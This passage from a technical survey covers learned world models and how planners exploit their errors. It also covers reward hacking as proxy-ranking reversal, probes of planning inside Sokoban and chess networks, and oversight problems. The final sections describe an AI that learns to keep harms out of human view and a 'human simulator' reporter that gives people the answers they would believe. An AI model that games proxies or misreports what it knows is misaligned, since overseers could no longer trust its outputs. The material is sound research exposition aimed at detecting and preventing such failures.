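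If a model's rewards and transition probabilities are nearly right everywhere, its estimates of value should also be nearly right. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, makes this precise by bounding the difference between any policy's value in the model and its value in the task. The bound grows as the agent looks further ahead.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the smallest limit that always holds. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let e be the largest error in an expected reward and δ the largest share of probability that the model gives to the wrong next states. The error in the value of any policy is then at most

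1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

Suppose the rewards are exact and δ is 0.01. With γ = 0.9, no policy can be worth more than 10, and the error in its value is at most 0.83. With the same δ but γ = 0.99, which gives distant rewards more weight, the maximum value is 100 and the error can be as large as 50, half the maximum.

The original lemma would allow an error of 99 in the second case. It adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so the total reaches 100% after 100 steps and then keeps growing. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability that the model still has in the right place, which is at least 0.99 after one step and at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100.

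These limits apply to one policy at a time. When a planner uses the model to choose a policy, the loss can be up to twice as large, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate the value of the best one. The lemma also uses the largest error for any state and action, so a single state and action missing from the data can bring δ close to 1, even if the model is accurate wherever it has data.

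### Reversed rankings

A planner needs its model to put policies in the right order, so the size of the errors is only part of the question. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by order alone. Write J(π) for the value of policy π from the start of the task. Given the same rewards, a model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_task(π) > J_task(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

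The locked-door model contained a reversal like this after the repairs.

The main theorem covers any set of policies that leaves some room to adjust every action probability slightly up or down. Unless all the policies in such a set have the same value in the model or in the task, the model either ranks them exactly as the task does or is exploitable. Examples of such sets are all policies, the policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best, and the policies that nearly always take the same action in each state.

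The proof uses small changes to a policy. Suppose p and q are the probabilities of taking certain actions in two states. Each percentage point added to p raises the policy's value by 5 in both the task and the model. Each point added to q raises the value by 4 in the model but does nothing in the task. Lowering p by one point and raising q by two then raises the predicted value by 3 and lowers the true value by 5, so the old and new policies form a reversed pair. Such a pair exists unless, whatever the starting policy, the same small changes raise the value in both the model and the task. In that case, all policies rank in the same order in both.

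This makes exploitability nearly unavoidable, but not necessarily serious. The reversal may be tiny or involve two bad policies a planner would never choose. An exploitable model can still lead to the best plan, as a proper value equivalent model does when it misjudges only policies that act at random. A search may also never reach the policies the model overrates, especially if something like MuZero's policy prior keeps it close to familiar behaviour.

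### The link with reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) had earlier used the same kind of definition for rewards. A designer often gives an agent a proxy, a stand-in for the reward the designer cares about. The proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in one order and the true reward ranks them in the other.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one, even though it ignores the kitchen. Whether a proxy that rewards every room equally is safe depends on the true values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5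 and 2, it is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, it is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

Skalse and colleagues proved that on large sets of policies, every proxy reward is hackable unless it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value. This result is a special case of the theorem about models. Also, whenever a false model reverses the ranking of two policies, there is a false reward that reverses it in the true environment. This false reward is given for each state and action that the policy ranked higher under the model uses more often than the other policy does. An observer who compared only those two policies could therefore attribute the agent's choice to either a false model or a false reward.

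The converse does not hold. If one reward function rewards pressing a red button and another rewards pressing a blue one, the second is hackable as a proxy for the first. But no false model of what the buttons do to the world could reverse the preference between them in the same way, because the reward depends only on which button the agent presses.

For a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always a proxy reward that ranks policies differently from the true reward but is not hackable. Their proof gradually changes the true reward until it ranks every pair of policies the other way round. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so at the first tie the new reward treats those policies as equal but has not yet reversed any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that the original proof needs,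 which rules out cases where all the policies tie at once.

This argument fails for transitions. A policy's value changes in proportion to the rewards but not to the transition probabilities, and probabilities cannot be negative, so a model has no exact opposite to move towards. The paper gives a counterexample with two states and two buttons, where pressing the correct button earns 1 and the state determines which button is correct. One policy always presses the correct button, another always presses the wrong one, and a third always presses the first button. Every possible model ranks these policies in the same order, with the always-correct policy first and the always-wrong policy last. The guarantee would require a safe model that ranks them differently, and no such model exists here.

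But no model can mislead a planner in this example either. The counterexample shows that the guarantee for rewards does not carry over, but it does not show that exploitation is unavoidable when an agent has only a few policies to choose from. It is still unknown which finite sets of policies allow safe but imperfect models.

### A safe horizon

A designer may not care about small reversals. The same paper calls a model ε-exploitable if the task prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, this cannot happen as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

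H = ½ · [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

δ is again the largest share of misplaced probability, and the rewards are exact. If ε is 1 and δ is 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. If δ falls to 0.0001, it is 101 steps. The agent therefore needs a model a hundred times as accurate to plan about nine times as far ahead. A simpler but stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which gives 10 and 100 steps respectively.

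A planner can still lose more than ε within the safe horizon. Suppose two policies are worth 10 and 8.5 in the task, but 9.2 and 9.3 in the model. If ε is 1, this does not count as a reversal, because the two values in the model are too close. The planner still chooses the second policy and loses 1.5. But the formula comes from Lobel and Parr's bound, which limits the loss within the safe horizon to 2ε.

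Any longer horizon is unsafe for some model with the same δ, but a particular model may be much safer than the formula implies. In the paper's three-state examples, where no policy can be worth more than 10, the overall size of a model's errors was a poor guide to how exploitable it was. One model with a δ of 0.81 had no reversal larger than 0.66, although the theoretical limit was 8.79. Another was more accurate, with a δ of 0.64, but had a reversal of 4.35. A third, with a δ of 0.14, had no reversals.

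The proofs cover only tasks with a finite number of states and actions, and they don't show how likely a planner is to find a reversal. Skalse and colleagues likewise say that a hackable proxy reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They note that some reversals are harmless because they involve complicated behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true one. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident. In experiments they cite, Pan and colleagues (2022) built proxy rewards for nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five.

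### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

If exploitation happens mostly where a model has little data, an agent could protect itself by detecting when it is in such a region. A common method is to train an ensemble, a group of models that learn the same task separately. The models should disagree more where they have less data. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether this disagreement works as a warning in the type of latent model that Dreamer agents use.

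Berger and colleagues trained models on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making three different bodies run or hop. Five extra networks learned to predict the next latent state, and the disagreement among them measured uncertainty. The researchers then started 50-step rollouts from the states with the lowest and highest uncertainty. A decoder translated the imagined states into body positions, and a simulator showed where the same actions would really have led.

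Errors in body position grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Uncertainty stayed low in rollouts from familiar states. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, it began high but soon fell to the same low level while the errors continued to grow, so an agent relying on it would have become more confident as its predictions got worse.

Berger and colleagues explain this by what they call attractor behaviour, in which the model's predictions drift towards states that were common in training. For example, a rollout that starts with a runner about to fall might soon show it running normally, although the real runner would be on the ground. The five networks make similar predictions about normal running, so their disagreement disappears. The researchers compared this model with one that predicts physical states directly. The second model's rollouts from an unfamiliar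 state became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high, so the warning still worked.

The drift also affects predicted rewards. Across 1,000 random starting points for each trained model, imagined rollouts consistently predicted more reward than the simulator gave. Berger and colleagues suggest that familiar states tend to be ones where the agent was doing well, so a rollout that drifts towards them predicts too much reward. This happens even without a planner exploiting the model's errors, but a policy trained on these rollouts could still learn to repeat behaviour that only the model rewards.

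The evidence that errors grow and uncertainty falls is stronger than the evidence for the attractor, which comes from two-dimensional plots of the best training run for each task. Berger and colleagues describe the attractor as an observation, not a definitive finding.

### Pessimism and shorter plans

Several methods keep a planner away from places where its model may be wrong. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward when the models in an ensemble disagree. MOReL stops a rollout once the disagreement passes a threshold. COMBO lowers the estimated value of actions that are missing from the data, without measuring disagreement. In the earlier example, suppose the penalty is 4 for the plan that the model overrates at 15 and 1 for the plan it correctly rates at 12. Both plans then score 11. A slightly larger penalty would make the planner choose the correctly rated plan, but would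 also make it reject some unfamiliar plans that are better.

Pessimism cannot help with mistakes that all the models in the ensemble share, and Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues gained little on average by penalising disagreement. A further problem in Dreamer-style models is that disagreement fades during long rollouts.

Smith and Winkler recommend a related remedy for the optimizer's curse, which is to treat each estimate sceptically by combining it with what one expected before the analysis. This moves extreme estimates closer to ordinary ones, and it removes the average overestimate of the chosen option if the prior expectations are right. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the necessary probabilities should come from.

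Shorter rollouts leave less time for errors to build up, and replanning replaces imagined states with real observations. In Berger and colleagues' experiments, the model's reward predictions were accurate when it received each new observation and predicted only one step ahead. Even from unfamiliar starting states, the errors in body position shrank as observations came in. MuZero also performed reasonably well with very shallow search trees.

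A short rollout leaves out rewards that come after it ends, so the agent needs a value network to estimate them, and that network can be wrong too. Replanning also does not help with a mistake that the agent cannot undo, such as the one at the locked door.

### Repairing the model with human judgements

Collecting more data where the model is wrong would fix the problem directly, but that can be expensive or dangerous. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, July 2026) proposes asking people to correct the model instead. A person may not know how to control a robot well but can easily see that objects should not pass through walls.

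The person sees two imagined sequences and says which one is more realistic. Training then adjusts the model so that the realistic sequence becomes more likely. If ℓ(A) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the states in sequence A, given its actions, then the predicted chance that the person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

When people compare a planner's imagined routes, it is important to ask them which is more realistic, not which is more successful. Suppose one route through a maze takes three steps by passing through a wall, and another takes seven by going around it. A person judging success might prefer the first, and training on that answer would reinforce exploiting the model's error.

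Each comparison provides little information, so a model trained only on comparisons needed about a million of them to become roughly as accurate as one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and requests comparisons most often for states where an ensemble's predictions differ. The table shows the percentage of transitions that models of different mazes predicted correctly before and after training on 1,600 comparisons.

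| Maze size | Before repair | States chosen uniformly | States chosen by RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, training on 100,000 comparisons from uniformly chosen states raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW reduced it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that training on states the model already predicted well can overwrite correct predictions.

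RENEW relies on ensemble disagreement, which Berger and colleagues saw fade in long rollouts. This fading should matter less for RENEW because its queries cover single steps. But those queries start from states in the original data, so they may miss states that a planner could reach only after several imagined steps.

In these experiments, a program made every comparison instead of people. It knew the true dynamics and made no errors, whereas real people would make mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the accuracy and uncertainty of the repaired models, not the quality of plans made with them. In the largest maze, about one transition in twenty was still wrong, and a single missing wall can be enough to give a planner a false shortcut.

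## What probes and behavioural tests find in networks with no built-in planner

RENEW repairs a world model that is easy to find because engineers built it as a separate part of the agent. Many networks have no such part and were not designed to look ahead. They turn a game position into a move, or a sequence of words into the next word. Training may still produce something inside them that works like a world model or a planner.

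Researchers can probe a network's internal activity for a plan or a fact about the world. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also intervene by changing the activity and watching what the network does. If a probe detects the plan "left at the next junction", they can overwrite that activity with the pattern for "right" and see which way the agent turns.

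Behavioural tests check whether a network's outputs all fit one coherent world, without examining its internals. For example, if two routes lead to the same street corner, the turns the network allows from there should not depend on which route was taken.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network that learns Sokoban by trial and error without a model. It behaves as if it plans, solving more levels when it gets extra time before its first move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside the network.

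The network has three layers, and each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues guessed that it would plan with two concepts, each of which gives a square one of five labels:

- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never"
- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never"

These labels describe the future, so the researchers could assign them only after watching a whole episode. They trained linear probes to predict a square's labels from the 32 numbers at that square. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. Adding the numbers from neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

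When Bush and colleagues drew the labels as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they sometimes changed course when a route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the plans decoded with the probes became better predictions of its later actions.

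To test whether the plans affected the agent's behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these patterns with random ones of similar size.

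| What the researchers redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The 200 levels of each kind were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, and the results for random patterns varied widely. Even so, the difference is large, and the agent followed the altered plan for a whole episode. The evidence that it evaluates its plans before acting is weaker, since it comes mainly from examples in which a plan improved.

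### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm in another DRC network. They did not need probes, because 59 of the 96 numbers the network holds for each square directly represent future movements. If the number for "box right" is high at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from there. Some of these numbers cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions.

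Erasing what these 59 numbers carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%. Changing the path numbers directly also controlled the agent better than changing them through probes. For the agent's own path, direct changes produced the intended next move 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a probe. For box paths, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also had weights on numbers that were only correlated with the plan.

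The network builds its plan as follows:

1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent start short pieces of path beside them.
2. Other filters extend each piece one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favour going straight over turning.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers. These stop the path and can spread back along it, erasing it so that another path can grow.
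4. Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

The filters in step 2 are part of a transition model, because they encode where each move leads. But they are the same at every square, so on their own they would extend a path through a wall. The negative numbers prevent this, much as the wall penalty did in the Value Iteration Network. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the numbers at one wall positive, the network planned a route through that wall.

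They found the same main parts in four more networks trained from different random starting points. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones its paths faded before reaching a target. They used what they had learned to strengthen the weights that maintain and extend paths, which let the network solve a 40 × 40 level. Their explanation does not cover how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

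### A value that ignores the length of the route

The game gives 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for removing it, 10 for solving the level and −0.1 for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues did not identify a part of the network that stores these rewards, but they found that the path numbers behave somewhat like values. Targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network picks the direction with the highest number. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call this "sort of a value function" in the slides for their 2026 conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

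A true value would be lower for a longer route, because each step subtracts 0.1 from the total reward. The path numbers leave out this penalty. To show this, the researchers put two unfinished paths in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer path was three squares short of the target and the shorter path was two, it chose the shorter.

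The network normally takes short routes because paths grow one square at a time, so a short one usually connects first. Someone who read only the values would conclude that the agent has no preference about how far it pushes a box, although its play suggests that it prefers short pushes. Predicting its choice in the planted case requires knowing how the search works.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser whose objective differs harmlessly from its training reward. The network's planning is well established, but its objective is less certain. The path numbers reflect both how good a route is and how far the search has got, so it is hard to tell which part represents a goal.

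### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone, which chooses a move without search. The network has 109 million parameters in 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each square.

They selected about 22,500 of 900,000 chess puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because these were the most likely to require look-ahead. They do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Each side's turn counts as one move, so the first and third moves are Leela's and the second is the opponent's reply.

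For each puzzle, the researchers made a copy with a small change, such as a missing piece, that affected which move was best. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activity at a single square from the altered run into the original one. In the tenth layer, doing this at the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among most other squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

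They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one number in it to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, while setting its other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to later moves and found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh, though the probe's accuracy was low for that move. The network also looks ahead along more than one line of play, and disrupting the squares involved in one line often made it choose the other. The mechanism depends on the type of puzzle. The component that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and much less in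 other puzzles.

### Correct plans that the network overrides

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela can compute the right move and then play a different one. They read off the move the network would output if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the solution but the final output did not.

When they repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles, the look-ahead still worked. The square of the third move mattered in the same layers as before, and a probe predicted that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solved. In 97% of cases, the network's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose.

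Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. They found the direction in the network's activity that made it give more weight to the opponent's threats, and pushed the activity the other way. This recovered 71.7% of the overridden solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%.

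With the same push, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the push does more than remove an override. This makes it less certain that a preference for safety explains the original failures. Whatever their cause, the failures are mistakes even by the standard of Leela's training, in which the network learns to match the results of a tree search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move.

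This is a serious limitation for predicting an agent's actions, because a researcher could find a correct plan in the network, show that it affects the output, and still wrongly predict that the network will follow it.

### Probes of two learned simulators

IRIS and DIAMOND are world models with no built-in planner. They learn to generate the next frame of an Atari game so that an agent can practise inside them. IRIS turns each frame into 16 codes and predicts the codes for the next frame, while DIAMOND generates frames by removing noise from an image. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) tested whether linear probes could predict the positions of objects from the models' internal activity. The table gives the best results for Breakout as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average position.

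| Source of the probe's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The results for the paddle and the score provide almost no evidence about the models, because a probe can read both from the screen itself. The results for the ball are better evidence, but most of the probe's accuracy comes from the part of IRIS that turns frames into codes, which already gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position before IRIS predicts anything. Zhang also probed positions but not velocities, and a model needs the ball's velocity to predict where it will go.

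Zhang also shifted the activity of IRIS along the directions that the probes had found. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96, which Zhang takes as evidence that the model uses the information. But the test measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball appeared where the shift should have put it. Large shifts in many other directions might also change the predictions. The Sokoban interventions are stronger evidence, because Bush and colleagues specified a new route and checked that the agent took it.

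### Good directions from an impossible map

Behavioural tests have produced more negative results. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain why it is not enough to check that a network's next step is legal. Their example is a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

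Three networks were trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east". One network trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after the street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and the third on random walks.

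All three networks gave valid routes at least 96% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. To test for a coherent map, Vafa and colleagues gave a network two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checked whether it accepted the same continuations after both. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen move with another legal one.

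| | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journeys in training | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Probe identifies current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same continuations from the same place | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of moves replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of moves replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
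| Valid routes, 50% of moves replaced | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 moves. Replacing 1% of moves would therefore disturb about a third of routes, which is close to the fall from 99% to 69%. This suggests that one detour was usually enough to ruin a route.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. The map for the network trained on random walks had streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and others that would have to pass over other streets. Occasional errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

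Yet this network coped best with detours, so an impossible map does not necessarily make an agent fragile, at least on the detours tested here. The reconstruction has to combine thousands of journeys into one map, but a driver only has to complete one journey at a time.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a network that predicts the movements of planets. It had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new ones its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

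F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

To see whether the network had learned anything like this, they trained it a little further on a new task and studied how it generalised. They reasoned that a network that already represents the forces should need few examples to predict them. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

They then trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

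They found a more orderly kind of error in networks trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. When they retrained these networks to reconstruct the board, the results were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right next moves. The networks seemed to merge boards that share the same legal moves. This is sensible for a network that only has to predict the next move, but it can fail when a new task depends on differences between the merged boards.

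### Kepler's ellipses

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the design of the orbit network made Newton's law hard to learn. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so it had to learn from data which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. In its representation of the bins, a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. Because the network could not measure distance, it could not calculate a force that depends on distance.

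Liu and colleagues built networks that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. They varied how many past positions the networks received as input. The table shows how well probes could read two kinds of quantity from the networks.

| Past positions the network sees | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
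| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network apparently fits an ellipse to the orbit and continues the curve. With only two, it cannot fit a curve, so it computes the force. The network that fits ellipses predicts more accurately over long periods. It therefore has a model of the orbits, even though it lacks a precise force. That model is correct for planets that travel in ellipses but would not help predict the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine.

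This reply explains a lot, but not everything. Liu and colleagues used a simpler task in which the masses never change, and they relied on probes instead of training the network on a new task. They also acknowledge that a probe can find only what researchers already know to look for. A researcher who probed only for forces would have missed how well the second network represents ellipses, and one who was satisfied with an R² of 0.9 would have concluded that both networks use both methods.

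### Language models

In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. The researchers then tested pairs of clue sets that leave the same arrangements possible, such as "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3". GPT-4 accepted the same further statements after both sets only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, did so 53% of the time. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but the test would work on any language model.

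Later studies have found related failures. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues showing that language models make inconsistent predictions about a molecule when its description changes form. Sandmann and colleagues compare Leela's overridden moves with cases in which a language model's middle layers contain the right answer but its last layers replace it. Halawi and colleagues found such cases in 2024 when the prompt contained false examples, as did Wang and colleagues in 2026 when the model deferred to a user's mistaken opinion.

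### Why the findings differ

Some of the contrast comes from the training data. A Sokoban agent learns by acting, so it has to deal with the results of its own bad moves. The taxi network trained on shortest routes had no examples of a driver recovering from a wrong turn. The network trained on random walks had many examples of odd routes and handled detours far better. It was also larger and had 31 times as much data, but that cannot be the whole reason. The network trained on routes with traffic was just as large, and it did slightly worse than the shortest-route network despite having 11 times as much data. Similarly, in Othello, a network trained on randomly generated games passed the coherence tests, while one trained on championship games failed them.

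Bush and colleagues asked whether an agent has a usable plan for its current level, while Vafa and colleagues asked whether thousands of answers are consistent with a single world. A network could pass the first test and fail the second, because a good plan for one journey does not require a correct map of the whole city. The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not conflict with the taxi results either, because it applies only to agents that succeed at a wide range of goals.

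The positive results also came from networks whose layout made plans easier to find. DRC and Leela both keep separate numbers for each square of the board, so researchers could guess where a plan would be and describe it as movements between squares. They would not have had this guide with a network like PiZero, which learns its own states and actions. If a probe for box movements failed there, the network might have no plan, or it might represent its plan in terms nobody had thought to look for.

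A successful probe cannot rule out a false model either. Probes identified the taxi's current intersection at least 91% of the time in networks that treated two arrivals at the same intersection differently. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed with their damaged simulators that a probe for the current state can miss errors in what the model predicts next. An intervention can show that the network uses the information the probe reads, but only in the situations where researchers try it. Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route in levels built to have exactly two routes. Leela's look-ahead affected its choice of move even in puzzles where the last layers overrode the look-ahead.

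## What the mismatch means for overseeing an agent

Bush and colleagues could look for a Sokoban agent's plan because they knew any plan would have to involve squares and boxes. An overseer may want to know whether a patient is safe or a building is secure, and the agent's learned model may contain nothing that matches those concepts. In that case, the overseer needs a way to translate between the model and human concepts.

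### Goals that outlive their model

A model's ontology is the set of things and states it includes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model, which may not contain atoms. Its goal no longer has a clear meaning, and the agent cannot plan until it reinterprets the goal.

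Designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. But they care about the world, and an input is only a proxy for it that the agent might tamper with. De Blanc instead translates each state s of the new model into probabilities φ over the states of the old one, and averages the old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(s₀ | s) · U_old(s₀)

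A program searches for φ and a second map in the opposite direction that together let either model be used in place of the other. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same prediction as using the original model directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map between the new model and the old one, from ten runs, matched each end to the same end and divided the new middle cell about equally between the two old inner cells. The right end therefore kept a utility of 1, and every other cell had 0.

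This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see the right end. If the goal had been to stand in the third cell from the left, the same map would give the fourth cell of the new corridor a utility of 1 and the third cell about 0.5, because it treats the old third cell as the one next to the right end. The designers might have meant the cell next to the right end, or they might have meant the third cell from the left. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models.

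### Valuing things that may not exist

People have the same problem with their own goals. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, represents a person as an agent with a causal model of the world. The model has variables X, and the person chooses the action a that maximises expected utility:

E[u(X) | do(a)]

Here do(a) means that the model computes the effects of taking action a. The person observes very few of the variables. Most, such as trees and other people's feelings, are latent variables that the person infers from what they see and hear. Utility depends mainly on the true values of these latent variables. For example, someone who hopes that a missing friend is happy wants the friend to be happy, not just to believe it.

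But a person may care about a latent variable that doesn't correspond to anything real, such as the happiness of ghosts. An AI system that tries to help a person may make wrong predictions if it plans with the person's model, but a better model may not contain the variables that the person cares about. The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, a person's latent variables correspond to in the world or in another model.

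Asking people to judge outcomes does not avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. People rank a world lower if they see mass graves in the news, so the AI learns to prefer worlds where killings stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would require them to foresee the consequences. Their own model of the world may not include the action at all, as when someone from a premodern society tries to judge genetic engineering.

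### Reporting the truth or what people would believe

If the AI's model contains a fact that people care about, they could try asking the AI for it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* using the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. A learned model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a planner picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show an old picture. The model must in some sense represent the trick to predict the video correctly, but the video does not show it.

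The obvious remedy is to train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the model's internal activity, using people's answers for scenes they understand. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would fit those answers equally well. One is a direct translator, which reads the diamond's location from the model's internal activity and reports it, and the other is a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

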